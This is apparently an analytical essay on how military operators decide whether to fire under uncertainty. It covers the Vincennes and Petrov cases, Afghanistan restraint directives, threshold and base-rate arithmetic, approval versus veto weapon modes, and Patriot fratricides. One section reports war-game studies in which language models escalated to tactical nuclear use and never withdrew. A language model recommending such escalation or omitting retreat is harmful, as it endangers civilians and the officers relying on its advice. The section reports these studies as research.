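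The mistake began when the first operator to track the aircraft labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Another operator then saw a military transponder code that the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he reported a possible F-14. Several people heard him, and someone put "F-14" on the large screen. Fogarty found that the code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator's receiver was still set to the area around the airport.

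The crew then went through the graduated procedure. They sent repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies, but did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. The airliner's pilots, busy with their climb and with air traffic control, were probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. At 20 miles, the ship pointed its fire-control radar at the aircraft. This would have alarmed a fighter pilot, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects such radar. The airliner did not respond to any of these steps, and the captain, Will Rogers, later gave this as one of his reasons for firing.

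Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he would have expected from a fighter. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Then a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending, when in fact it had been climbing since take-off. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

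The crew's recent experience may have made the error easier to make. In the previous month, American ships in the region had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A sailor who had watched those challenges would have learned that challenged aircraft were nearly always military, yet more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week.

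Fogarty believed the lesson of the Stark contributed to the shooting, and he listed it among the grounds for Rogers' decision. But he found that Rogers had acted within the rules, and he recommended leaving them unchanged. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and some of his crew took it for a regular pilgrim flight. The ships faced different situations, since the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it, but the same command's rules were compatible with both captains' judgments.

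The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label, and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect that the aircraft was linked to the gunboats "until proved otherwise".

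This is almost the reverse of the presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I. Crowe put the burden of proof on the aircraft, whose crew did not know they were being challenged. His reasoning does follow from the captain's position, since Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. But if Crowe was right, better reporting inside the ship would not have saved Flight 655, and only a different rule about doubt could have. Crist's view seems more plausible. Rogers had already held his fire once because a single sign did not fit, so a correct report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him hold it again.

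### Did the Aegis system identify the airliner?

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and weapons and can track many aircraft at once. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a paper mainly about an experiment with West Point cadets, that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. They call this an example of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. They cite an earlier publication of their own as the source.

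The official investigation does not support the claim as stated. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever promoted Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this. The radar could not show an aircraft's size. The labels "assumed enemy" and "F-14" came from the crew, and Aegis did not offer "airliner" as an alternative for them to reject.

The ship's data tapes show that Aegis measured the aircraft's course, speed and altitude correctly, recorded a steady climb, and received only a Mode III transponder code. Airliners use Mode III, but so can military aircraft, which is why Fogarty called it the least reliable of the codes. These data suggested that the aircraft was an airliner but did not prove it. Fogarty thought that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the system's data alone.

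Algorithm aversion is therefore a poor description of what happened. Rogers' adviser trusted his colleagues' spoken reports, telling investigators that he had "no reason to doubt them", and never looked at the data. Algorithm aversion would have meant seeing the data and distrusting them. The large screens in front of the senior officers could not show altitude in real time, so the officers had to get it from a smaller display or from somebody else. The false F-14 report also started with a genuine machine reading that the operator attached to the wrong aircraft.

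The crew's account persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the aircraft had been diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing and inside the corridor.

### Restraint in Afghanistan

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive telling leaders to "scrutinize and limit" air strikes and similar force against houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. He argued that troops could win individual fights and still lose the war if they alienated the population. Troops remained free to defend themselves, but he expected them to consider withdrawing from a fight near a house if they could do so safely.

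The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths fell even though the number of foreign troops rose steeply over the same period. McChrystal's directive cannot account for the whole decline, since it was issued halfway through 2009 and his predecessor had already issued milder orders of the same kind.

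Deaths among the foreign troops rose from about 300 in 2008 to about 700 in 2010, and critics blamed the directive. During the same period, the United States was sending tens of thousands more soldiers into areas that the Taliban held, where many of them died from roadside bombs that no air strike would have prevented. The totals are not enough to separate the directive's effect from that of the larger and more dangerous campaign.

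In a 2010 working paper, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro compared violence in Afghan districts after incidents in which international forces had harmed civilians. They estimated that a typical incident with two civilian casualties led to about six additional attacks in an average district over the next six weeks. Restraint may therefore protect troops as well as civilians, but the troops who benefit may be those who patrol the district a month later rather than those who took the risk of going without an air strike.

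The battle of Ganjgal in September 2009 became the main example for critics of McChrystal's directive. Insurgents ambushed Afghan soldiers and their American trainers near a village, and officers in a command post refused or delayed much of the artillery and air support that the trainers requested. Five Americans died as a result of the battle. Military investigators blamed inadequate leadership in the command post, and the directive's exception for self-defence should have covered the ambushed troops. On this reading, the officers applied a stricter rule than the one McChrystal had written.

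His successor, General David Petraeus, seems to have recognised the problem. His revised directive of August 2010 kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. When an order calls for restraint, each level of command has a reason to add restrictions as a margin of safety, and the operator must follow all of them.

### "Near certainty"

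In May 2013 President Obama approved a stricter standard for strikes on suspected terrorists outside areas of active hostilities, in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. It required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians.

The effect of the 2013 standard is difficult to measure. The US government later estimated that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians, but it published only a single total for the whole period, so the effect of the 2013 change can't be isolated. Independent groups counted several times as many civilian deaths. Their figures for Pakistan show these deaths falling well before the standard existed, partly because there were fewer strikes. American casualties can't be used to measure the effect either, because drone crews are not in danger from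 the people they watch. The standard's disadvantage is that it let some targets escape, but nobody can reliably count them or what they did afterwards.

The standard also depends on what the operators can see. In January 2015 an American strike in Pakistan, near the Afghan border, killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. After long surveillance of the compound, officials had been nearly certain that no civilians were there, because the hostages never came into view.

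### The American turn of 2025 and 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, rejects the tradition of restraint. "We also don't fight with stupid rules of engagement," he told several hundred generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, on September 30, 2025. He promised "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters."

There are serious arguments against restrictive rules. An enemy can learn from them where to hide, and the immediate danger falls on people who did not write them. The person on the spot often knows more than the headquarters staff who drafted the order. The battle of Ganjgal shows that caution can get people killed, even if the written rule was not at fault there.

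The case for looser rules is weaker on the harm they could cause. The crew of the Vincennes had broad authority to defend the ship and shot down an airliner, and the research on Afghanistan suggests that killing civilians leads to more attacks on troops. Broader authority also doesn't help an operator tell whether the label on the screen is wrong. Although a speech doesn't change the definition of hostile intent, operators learn from it whether their superiors are more likely to forgive firing on a civilian or failing to fire on an attacker, and they will probably remember this when in doubt.

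On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to shorten the approval process for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov, it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. An official who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. If an approval authority does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

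Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated November 5, with minor changes that mostly concerned which lawyers handle the reviews. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth wrote, "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions."

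As the department said, the memorandum does not change the existing rules on the operational use of counter-drone systems, so a guard who sees an unknown drone over a base has no more authority to bring it down than before. But if officials refuse to give the guard a jammer, the refusal now requires a signature and an explanation. ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for an approval, so an official in doubt has a reason to approve.

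That could be an improvement if the old process mostly caused pointless delay. A surge of unauthorised drones has flown over bases, and the memorandum stops the services from repeating each other's safety reviews. But it also calls for interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, so operators can use a system before its longer-term documentation is complete. Some operators may therefore have to make decisions with equipment whose weaknesses nobody has fully documented yet.

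### War games on escalation

Real crises are rare and never repeat under controlled conditions, so researchers use war games to study how people escalate. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, ran games in which national security professionals responded after an adversary shot down one of their aircraft, which was crewed in some games and a drone in others. Teams that lost a drone retaliated less forcefully. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he argues that losing a drone creates less pressure for revenge, which gives leaders room to hold back.

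In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected Iranian deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But the lower stakes of losing a drone could also make crises more frequent if governments send drones where they would not risk a pilot, or if adversaries feel freer to shoot them down.

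In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts, working in teams, play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave the same scenario to language models from OpenAI. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers depended on the model used and how the task was set up. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its decisions.

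*AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026 by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tested newer models than that experiment did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly.

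These results are better evidence about models acting as heads of state than about human operators. Payne's games included no human who could refuse a recommendation, and 21 games between three models are a small sample, played under rules the researcher chose. The results are still a reason for caution about software that recommends courses of action in a crisis. Such a model may omit retreat from the options it gives an officer, who would then have to think of it unaided.

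## How certain an operator must be before acting

The captains of the Vincennes and the Sides tracked the same airliner under the same command's rules, but only the captain of the Vincennes fired. They may have disagreed about how likely the aircraft was to be hostile, or about how likely it had to be before they would fire. Treating an operator default as a decision threshold separates these two explanations. The threshold is how probable it must be that a target is hostile before the operator acts.

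### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, F the cost of a wrong strike and M the cost of wrongly holding fire. Correct decisions cost nothing. An operator who fires makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Firing is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

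p > F / (F + M)

If a wrong strike is four times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the operator should fire only when the probability that the target is hostile is above 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. This threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If the two are equally bad, the operator should fire at anything more likely hostile than not. A captain who thinks losing the ship would be four times as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft has a threshold of 0.2, and so would fire at some aircraft that are probably harmless. The ratio can also be worked out from the threshold. An operator who insists on 99 percent certainty is treating a wrong strike as 99 times as bad as wrongly holding fire.

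Doctors have had the same formula since 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the formula above. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that a doctor may treat suspected malaria on fairly weak evidence, because the disease can kill quickly, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

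The formula is a poor guide to what people do. Doctors have not used it widely, partly because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm in both the probability and the costs. A sailor could easily make this mistake by calling a track hostile because it would be so dangerous if it were, when that danger should affect only M and not p.

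### Why the same alert means different things in different places

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless ones. The chance that an alert is right also depends on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

If 2 percent of tracks are hostile, then 10,000 tracks include 200 hostile ones and 9,800 harmless ones. The detector flags 190 of the hostile tracks and 490 of the harmless ones. Since 190 of the 680 alerts are correct, the probability p that a flagged track is hostile is about 0.28, far below the threshold of 0.8. If half of the 10,000 tracks are hostile, the detector flags 4,750 hostile tracks and 250 harmless ones, and p is 0.95.

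This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply with odds. An alert from this detector is 19 times as likely for a hostile track as for a harmless one (95 percent against 5), so it multiplies the odds that the track is hostile by 19. For a single alert to raise p above 0.8, at least about 17 percent of the tracks must be hostile. An operator who fires at every "hostile" label will be wrong about one time in 20 where half the tracks are hostile, and more than seven times in ten where only 2 percent are. Operators who move from a front line to a busy shipping lane therefore need to trust the label less, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

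A second alert would raise p from 0.28 to 0.88, but only if the second detector's errors are independent of the first's. Two detectors trained on the same images may well misidentify the same farm truck.

It can also be hard to know which base rate to use. A sailor on the Vincennes who started from the aircraft that American ships had recently challenged, nearly all of them military, would need little further evidence to believe the approaching aircraft was an F-14. A sailor who started from the heavy airline traffic over the Gulf would need much more. Neither base rate quite fits an aircraft that has just left an airport used by both civilian and military planes and is flying towards a gunfight.

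### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow where Soviet officers monitored early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", Petrov recalled in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). In less than five minutes he decided the alert was false, and he reported it as a malfunction.

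In The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), Stanislav Petrov explained why he judged the 1983 missile alert to be false. He had often heard that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. He also knew that the satellite system was "raw" because the authorities had rushed it into service. The first reason made a five-missile alert less likely if there was an attack, and the second made an alert more likely if there wasn't. Ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weaker evidence because they could not have seen the missiles until some minutes after the satellites did.

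Some invented numbers show how much the base rate matters here. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the new system produced a false alarm like this once in 1,000 nights. Even if the system never missed a real attack, the probability of an attack after an alert would be only about 1 percent. Nobody knows the true figures, but both sides had false alarms. In the United States, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, computer tests and worn-out chips had produced several false warnings of Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980.

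The five reported launches were also not independent evidence. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds above a missile field in Montana reflected sunlight into a single satellite's sensors, and that the count rose as different clouds caught the light. An officer who treated each report as independent confirmation would soon have been almost sure of a war.

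Petrov was much less confident than this arithmetic suggests he could have been. "I was only 50/50," he told the Associated Press in an interview published in the Macau Daily Times as *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). Even at those odds, calling the alert false could make sense if wrongly confirming it might start a nuclear war and wrongly dismissing it would deprive the leadership of a few minutes of warning. But Petrov said in the same interview that he had no time to think about starting a world war and was trying to judge how reliable the computer was. He gave these interviews decades later, so the exact odds should not be given too much weight.

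The popular story of Stanislav Petrov probably exaggerates how much depended on him. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and nuclear expert, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. But according to the BBC, protocol required Petrov to rely on the computer readouts, and he believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on. If he was right, whether the alarm was passed on depended on who was on shift.

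### Telling targets apart, and being ready to say "hostile"

An operator's error rate depends both on how well they can tell hostile targets from harmless ones and on how much evidence they require before calling a target hostile. Signal detection theory separates the two. In the theory, each target gives the operator some amount of evidence that it is hostile. Hostile targets usually give more than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The operator sets a threshold, called the criterion, and says "hostile" whenever the evidence exceeds it. This is a hit if the target is hostile and a false alarm if it is harmless. If the evidence doesn't exceed the criterion, the result is a miss when the target is hostile and a correct rejection when it is harmless.

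Sensitivity is how well the operator tells the two groups apart. Psychologists measure it as d′, the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, assuming both groups follow bell curves of the same width. For the detector with 95 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms, d′ is about 3.3. Bias is where the criterion lies, or how readily the operator says "hostile".

Suppose a commander orders the crew to be surer before calling a track hostile, and the crew sets the detector to catch only 80 percent of hostile tracks. Its d′ is still 3.3, so the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.7 percent. Among the same 10,000 tracks, of which 200 are hostile, false alarms fall from 490 to about 70, but missed attackers rise from 10 to 40. The probability that a track is hostile when the detector gives an alert rises from 0.28 to about 0.69, which is still below 0.8. An order to be more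 aggressive would reduce missed attackers but increase false alarms. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the commander has to give the crew better sensors, better training or more time.

This makes it hard to judge a unit by its mistakes. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* raises the same problem in trauma care. When doctors decide whether to transfer injured patients to another hospital, their error rates reflect both how well they recognise severe injuries and how inclined they are to transfer patients when unsure. Similarly, the fall in civilian deaths in Afghanistan after 2008 may show only that troops had become more reluctant to call in air strikes, not that they had become better at recognising insurgents.

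In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024), Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues measured both quantities in 79 male soldiers. The soldiers learned a friendly and an enemy camouflage pattern, then decided in virtual reality whether to shoot approaching figures. Some figures wore a blend of the two patterns, with the split as close as 51 to 49 percent. Each mistake brought an electric shock in one session and only a vibration in the other.

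The threat of a shock affected how long the soldiers took to decide and how confident they felt, but changed neither their sensitivity nor their bias. Earlier experiments had found that threat made people more likely to shoot, so they hit more enemies and more friends. The new result doesn't settle whether threat has this effect in combat, because the threat of a shock raised the soldiers' physical arousal without changing the emotions they reported. The researchers varied the shocks and the camouflage but not the soldiers' orders, so the experiment can't show how far a commander can move the criterion.

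### When to wait for more information

The threshold formula compares firing with holding fire, but an operator can often look again first. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to affect what the doctor does. The same principle can help an operator decide whether to look again.

Suppose again that F is four times M, and that a second, independent sensor is as accurate as the first. At p = 0.28 the operator should hold fire anyway, so they lose little more than the sensor's time by taking a second look. If the second sensor also indicates a hostile target, p rises to 0.88 and the operator can fire.

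At p = 0.9, an operator without a second look would fire, with an expected loss of 0.1 × F, or 0.4M. A second look that found nothing would reduce p to 0.32, so the operator would hold fire. Acting on the second look reduces the expected loss to 0.065M if nothing happens in the meantime. Waiting is still worthwhile if the chance that a real enemy attacks or escapes during the delay is below about 39 percent. That may be true of a parked rocket launcher but probably isn't true of an attacking aircraft one minute from the ship. At p = 0.99 there is no point in waiting, because even a negative result would leave p at 0.84, and the operator would still fire.

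If the operator can fire later, M, the harm from wrongly holding fire now, is only the harm caused by the delay. This can be small, which raises the level of certainty needed to fire immediately. The operator cannot similarly correct a strike on the wrong target.

### "Reasonable certainty" in numbers

Written standards rarely express the required certainty as a probability. At the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the US military defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military target. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object that the word "positive" suggests a fixed level of certainty, when the level the law requires depends on the circumstances. President Obama's "near certainty" standard was stricter. Under Britain's standard, only "substantial doubt" triggers the presumption of civilian status.

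People can attach very different odds to the same phrase. In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

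ICD 203, a directive that governs how American intelligence analysts write, has equated "nearly certain" with a probability of 95 to 99 percent since 2015. It doesn't define how certain an operator must be to strike, but one who applied that range would be treating a wrong strike as 19 to 99 times as bad as wrongly holding fire.

In a survey of American federal judges that C.M.A. McCauliff published in 1982, the judges on average put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 90 percent and "clear and convincing" evidence at about 75 percent. The law professor Geoffrey Corn, in a proposal that Schmitt and Schauss describe, would require something like clear and convincing evidence for attacks on unconventional targets outside areas of active hostilities, and less for ordinary battlefield targets. By the judges' average, his strictest standard is about 75 percent, well below what most people would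 understand by Obama's "near certainty" for the same kind of strike. An operator with a minute to decide may read these words differently from analysts and judges.

### Where the formula stops helping

Schmitt and Schauss propose that the value of the effect an attacker wants, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, must exceed the harm from hitting a wrong target, multiplied by the probability of causing it. The probability of achieving the effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the strike kills, and how much the death contributes to the effect. If the strike is equally likely to kill whether or not the identification is correct, that factor cancels out. The probability that the identification is correct must then exceed F / (F + M), where F is the harm from hitting a wrong target and M is the value of the effect multiplied by the death's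 contribution to it. If the enemy can replace a dead commander quickly, so that killing him achieves only half the intended effect, a threshold that would otherwise be 0.8 rises to about 0.89.

They warn against applying this mechanically, because nobody can put exact numbers on the value of an attack or its chance of success. A captain, a lawyer and the family in the truck would also choose very different values for the cost, F. The probability, p, is rarely known either, since the base rate of enemy fighters is hard to estimate when they hide among civilians. A "95 percent" score on the screen can't be used as p unless somebody has checked such scores against outcomes in a similar place.

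The more serious disagreement is about whether a valuable enough target can justify firing at someone who is probably a civilian. The formula permits this when M is four times F. Schmitt and Schauss accept that a very valuable target may justify an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification, although they rule out attacks based on mere speculation. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work they discuss, also lets the required certainty vary with the stakes, but he always requires the evidence that the person is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected. Britain's statement that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops partly supports Schmitt and Schauss. Haque's requirement seems closer to the treaty text, which tells attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt and makes no exception for valuable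 targets.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries that AI decision-support systems will turn legal and ethical judgments into numerical thresholds. Her main subject is proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, but a threshold for certainty carries a similar danger. If software displayed 0.81 beside a threshold of 0.8, an operator might feel entitled to stop thinking. The formula is safer to use beforehand, when commanders can argue about F and M and test whether an alert means the same thing over a city as at the front.

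An operator who is certain that an enemy is a lawful target may still doubt whether to fire, because they do not want to shoot him. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) mentions the old problem of the "naked soldier", an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine when someone gets him in their sights.

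## Weapon settings that decide what happens if the operator does nothing

An operator who keeps looking for better evidence may run out of time before finding it. The weapon's preset then determines whether it fires.

### One hesitation, two outcomes

In the invented warship case, an unidentified object could strike in one minute. Suppose an interceptor would help only if the crew launched it within 40 seconds.

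In approval mode, the computer assigns a launcher, calculates where the interceptor would meet the object, and prompts the operator to approve firing. The ship does not fire without that approval. After 40 seconds, the operator is still comparing the label with the object's course, and the chance to fire passes. Not firing spares the passengers if the object is an airliner, but a missile may hit the ship.

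In veto mode, the computer makes the same calculations and starts a 40-second countdown. If the operator has the same doubts and is still comparing the label with the course when the countdown ends, the interceptor launches.

Veto mode is better than approval mode when the probability that an undecided track is hostile exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a wrong strike and M is the harm from wrongly holding fire. The same threshold applies when the operator does decide. Suppose again that F is four times M, which puts the threshold at 80 percent, and that the operator fails to decide in time on 100 flagged tracks. In the shipping lane, where 28 percent of flagged tracks are hostile, approval mode lets 28 attackers through, for a total harm of 28M. Veto mode fires at 72 harmless tracks, for a total harm of 72F, or 288M. At the front, where 95 percent are hostile, the total harm is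 95M in approval mode and 5F, or 20M, in veto mode.

Operators probably hesitate most over unclear tracks, so fewer of the undecided tracks will be hostile than these averages suggest. This favours approval mode. Someone also has to choose the preset in advance, and the ship may have sailed from the front into the shipping lane by the time the preset takes effect.

### Why people leave presets alone

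Research outside the military suggests that presets also affect what people choose when they have time to decide. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 online volunteers to imagine they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. Forty-two percent chose to be donors when they had to opt in, compared with 82 percent when they had to opt out, although opting out took only a click.

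Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 such studies, with 73,675 participants, in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). On average, presets shifted choices toward the preset option by 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, though several studies found no significant effect and in two, people chose the preset option less often. Presets had more influence when people took them as a recommendation. A crew could easily take veto mode as the captain's recommendation to let the weapon fire unless something is clearly wrong.

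People also tend to judge harm they cause by acting more severely than harm they allow. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found in 1990 that many people would refuse to give a child a vaccine that might be fatal, even if the disease was more likely to kill the child. In veto mode, the weapon fires unless the operator stops it, so operators may find it easier to allow a doubtful shot than in approval mode, where they must authorize it.

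None of these people was deciding whether to shoot. Danger could make a sailor much more attentive than someone filling in a form, but a deadline also makes it more likely that the sailor won't decide in time. The size of the effect at a weapons console is unknown.

### Experiments with consent and exception

Human-factors researchers call approval mode "management by consent" and veto mode "management by exception". Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared both with manual control in 2002. Each volunteer supervised simulated aircraft searching for targets, and the researchers varied the number of aircraft and the reliability of the computer's advice. Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under management by exception or manual control.

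In a later simulation, each operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set list of targets within a time limit. The tests covered four levels of computer support, with either frequent or infrequent changes of plan. Management by exception, the highest level of support, gave the best performance on several measures but led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target, so which preset was best depended on how much weight those mistakes were given.

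Requiring consent has its own weakness, because it is a useful safeguard only if the operator understands what they are agreeing to. In *Management-by-Consent in Human–Machine Systems* (2001), Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter gave 30 airline pilots eight simulated descents, each containing a conflict between air traffic control's instructions and the pilots' goals, or between the instructions and what the autopilot was about to do. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the machine go ahead, especially when short of time. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected.

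### What air-defence crews set in advance

The choice between approval and veto is usually one setting among many. A Patriot battery, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, has a radar, a control station and several launchers. MIT Technology Review describes how the computer's conclusions appear as icons on a screen at the control station. The icon depends on criteria programmed earlier, such as the flight profile that counts as a missile. Crews also load the codes for identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. Planners set the routes, heights and speeds that friendly aircraft should use when returning. The launchers can be ready or on standby.

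A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if the operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on the author's more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on such systems, much of it for the US Army. Hawley writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could be in the way. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is much more air traffic. When the Army fielded it in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army came to trust it.

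Crews of ships with the Aegis combat system can set finer conditions. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that they write "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules based on, for example, a tracked object's speed, altitude and heading. When an object matches a statement, the system can request approval or launch automatically, depending on the statement. A separate fire-inhibit switch blocks every launch, regardless of the statements.

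A close-in gun such as the American Phalanx is a ship's last defence against a missile. It has its own radar, calculates from speed and course whether an object threatens the ship, and in automatic mode opens fire by itself. The gun on the USS Stark was on stand-by in 1987 and did not fire. In February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal that confuse a missile's radar. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

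### The Tornado, March 2003

On March 22, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, traces the error to the computer's criteria. Programmers had made them broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado met the criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

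The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so its crew did not know to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The battery could send queries in an encrypted mode, but not in a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it reached headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. The battery's crew therefore knew little about what else was in the air.

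The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had spent little training time on false alarms. The American investigation also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

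The British summary does not give the battery's mode, but it describes the crew as deciding to launch. If that is right, requiring approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew's training gave them every reason to approve the launch.

### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot. They had in effect added an approval step to veto mode, using a switch that wasn't designed for it.

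On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the mode or had forgotten it under pressure.

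The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the place where the missile should have been. It found a US Navy F/A-18 there and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a somewhat different official finding, that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile.

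A Patriot crew can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had not done so. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and based on hindsight. The director had tried to keep his options open, but his order, according to Hawley, removed the only thing preventing a launch.

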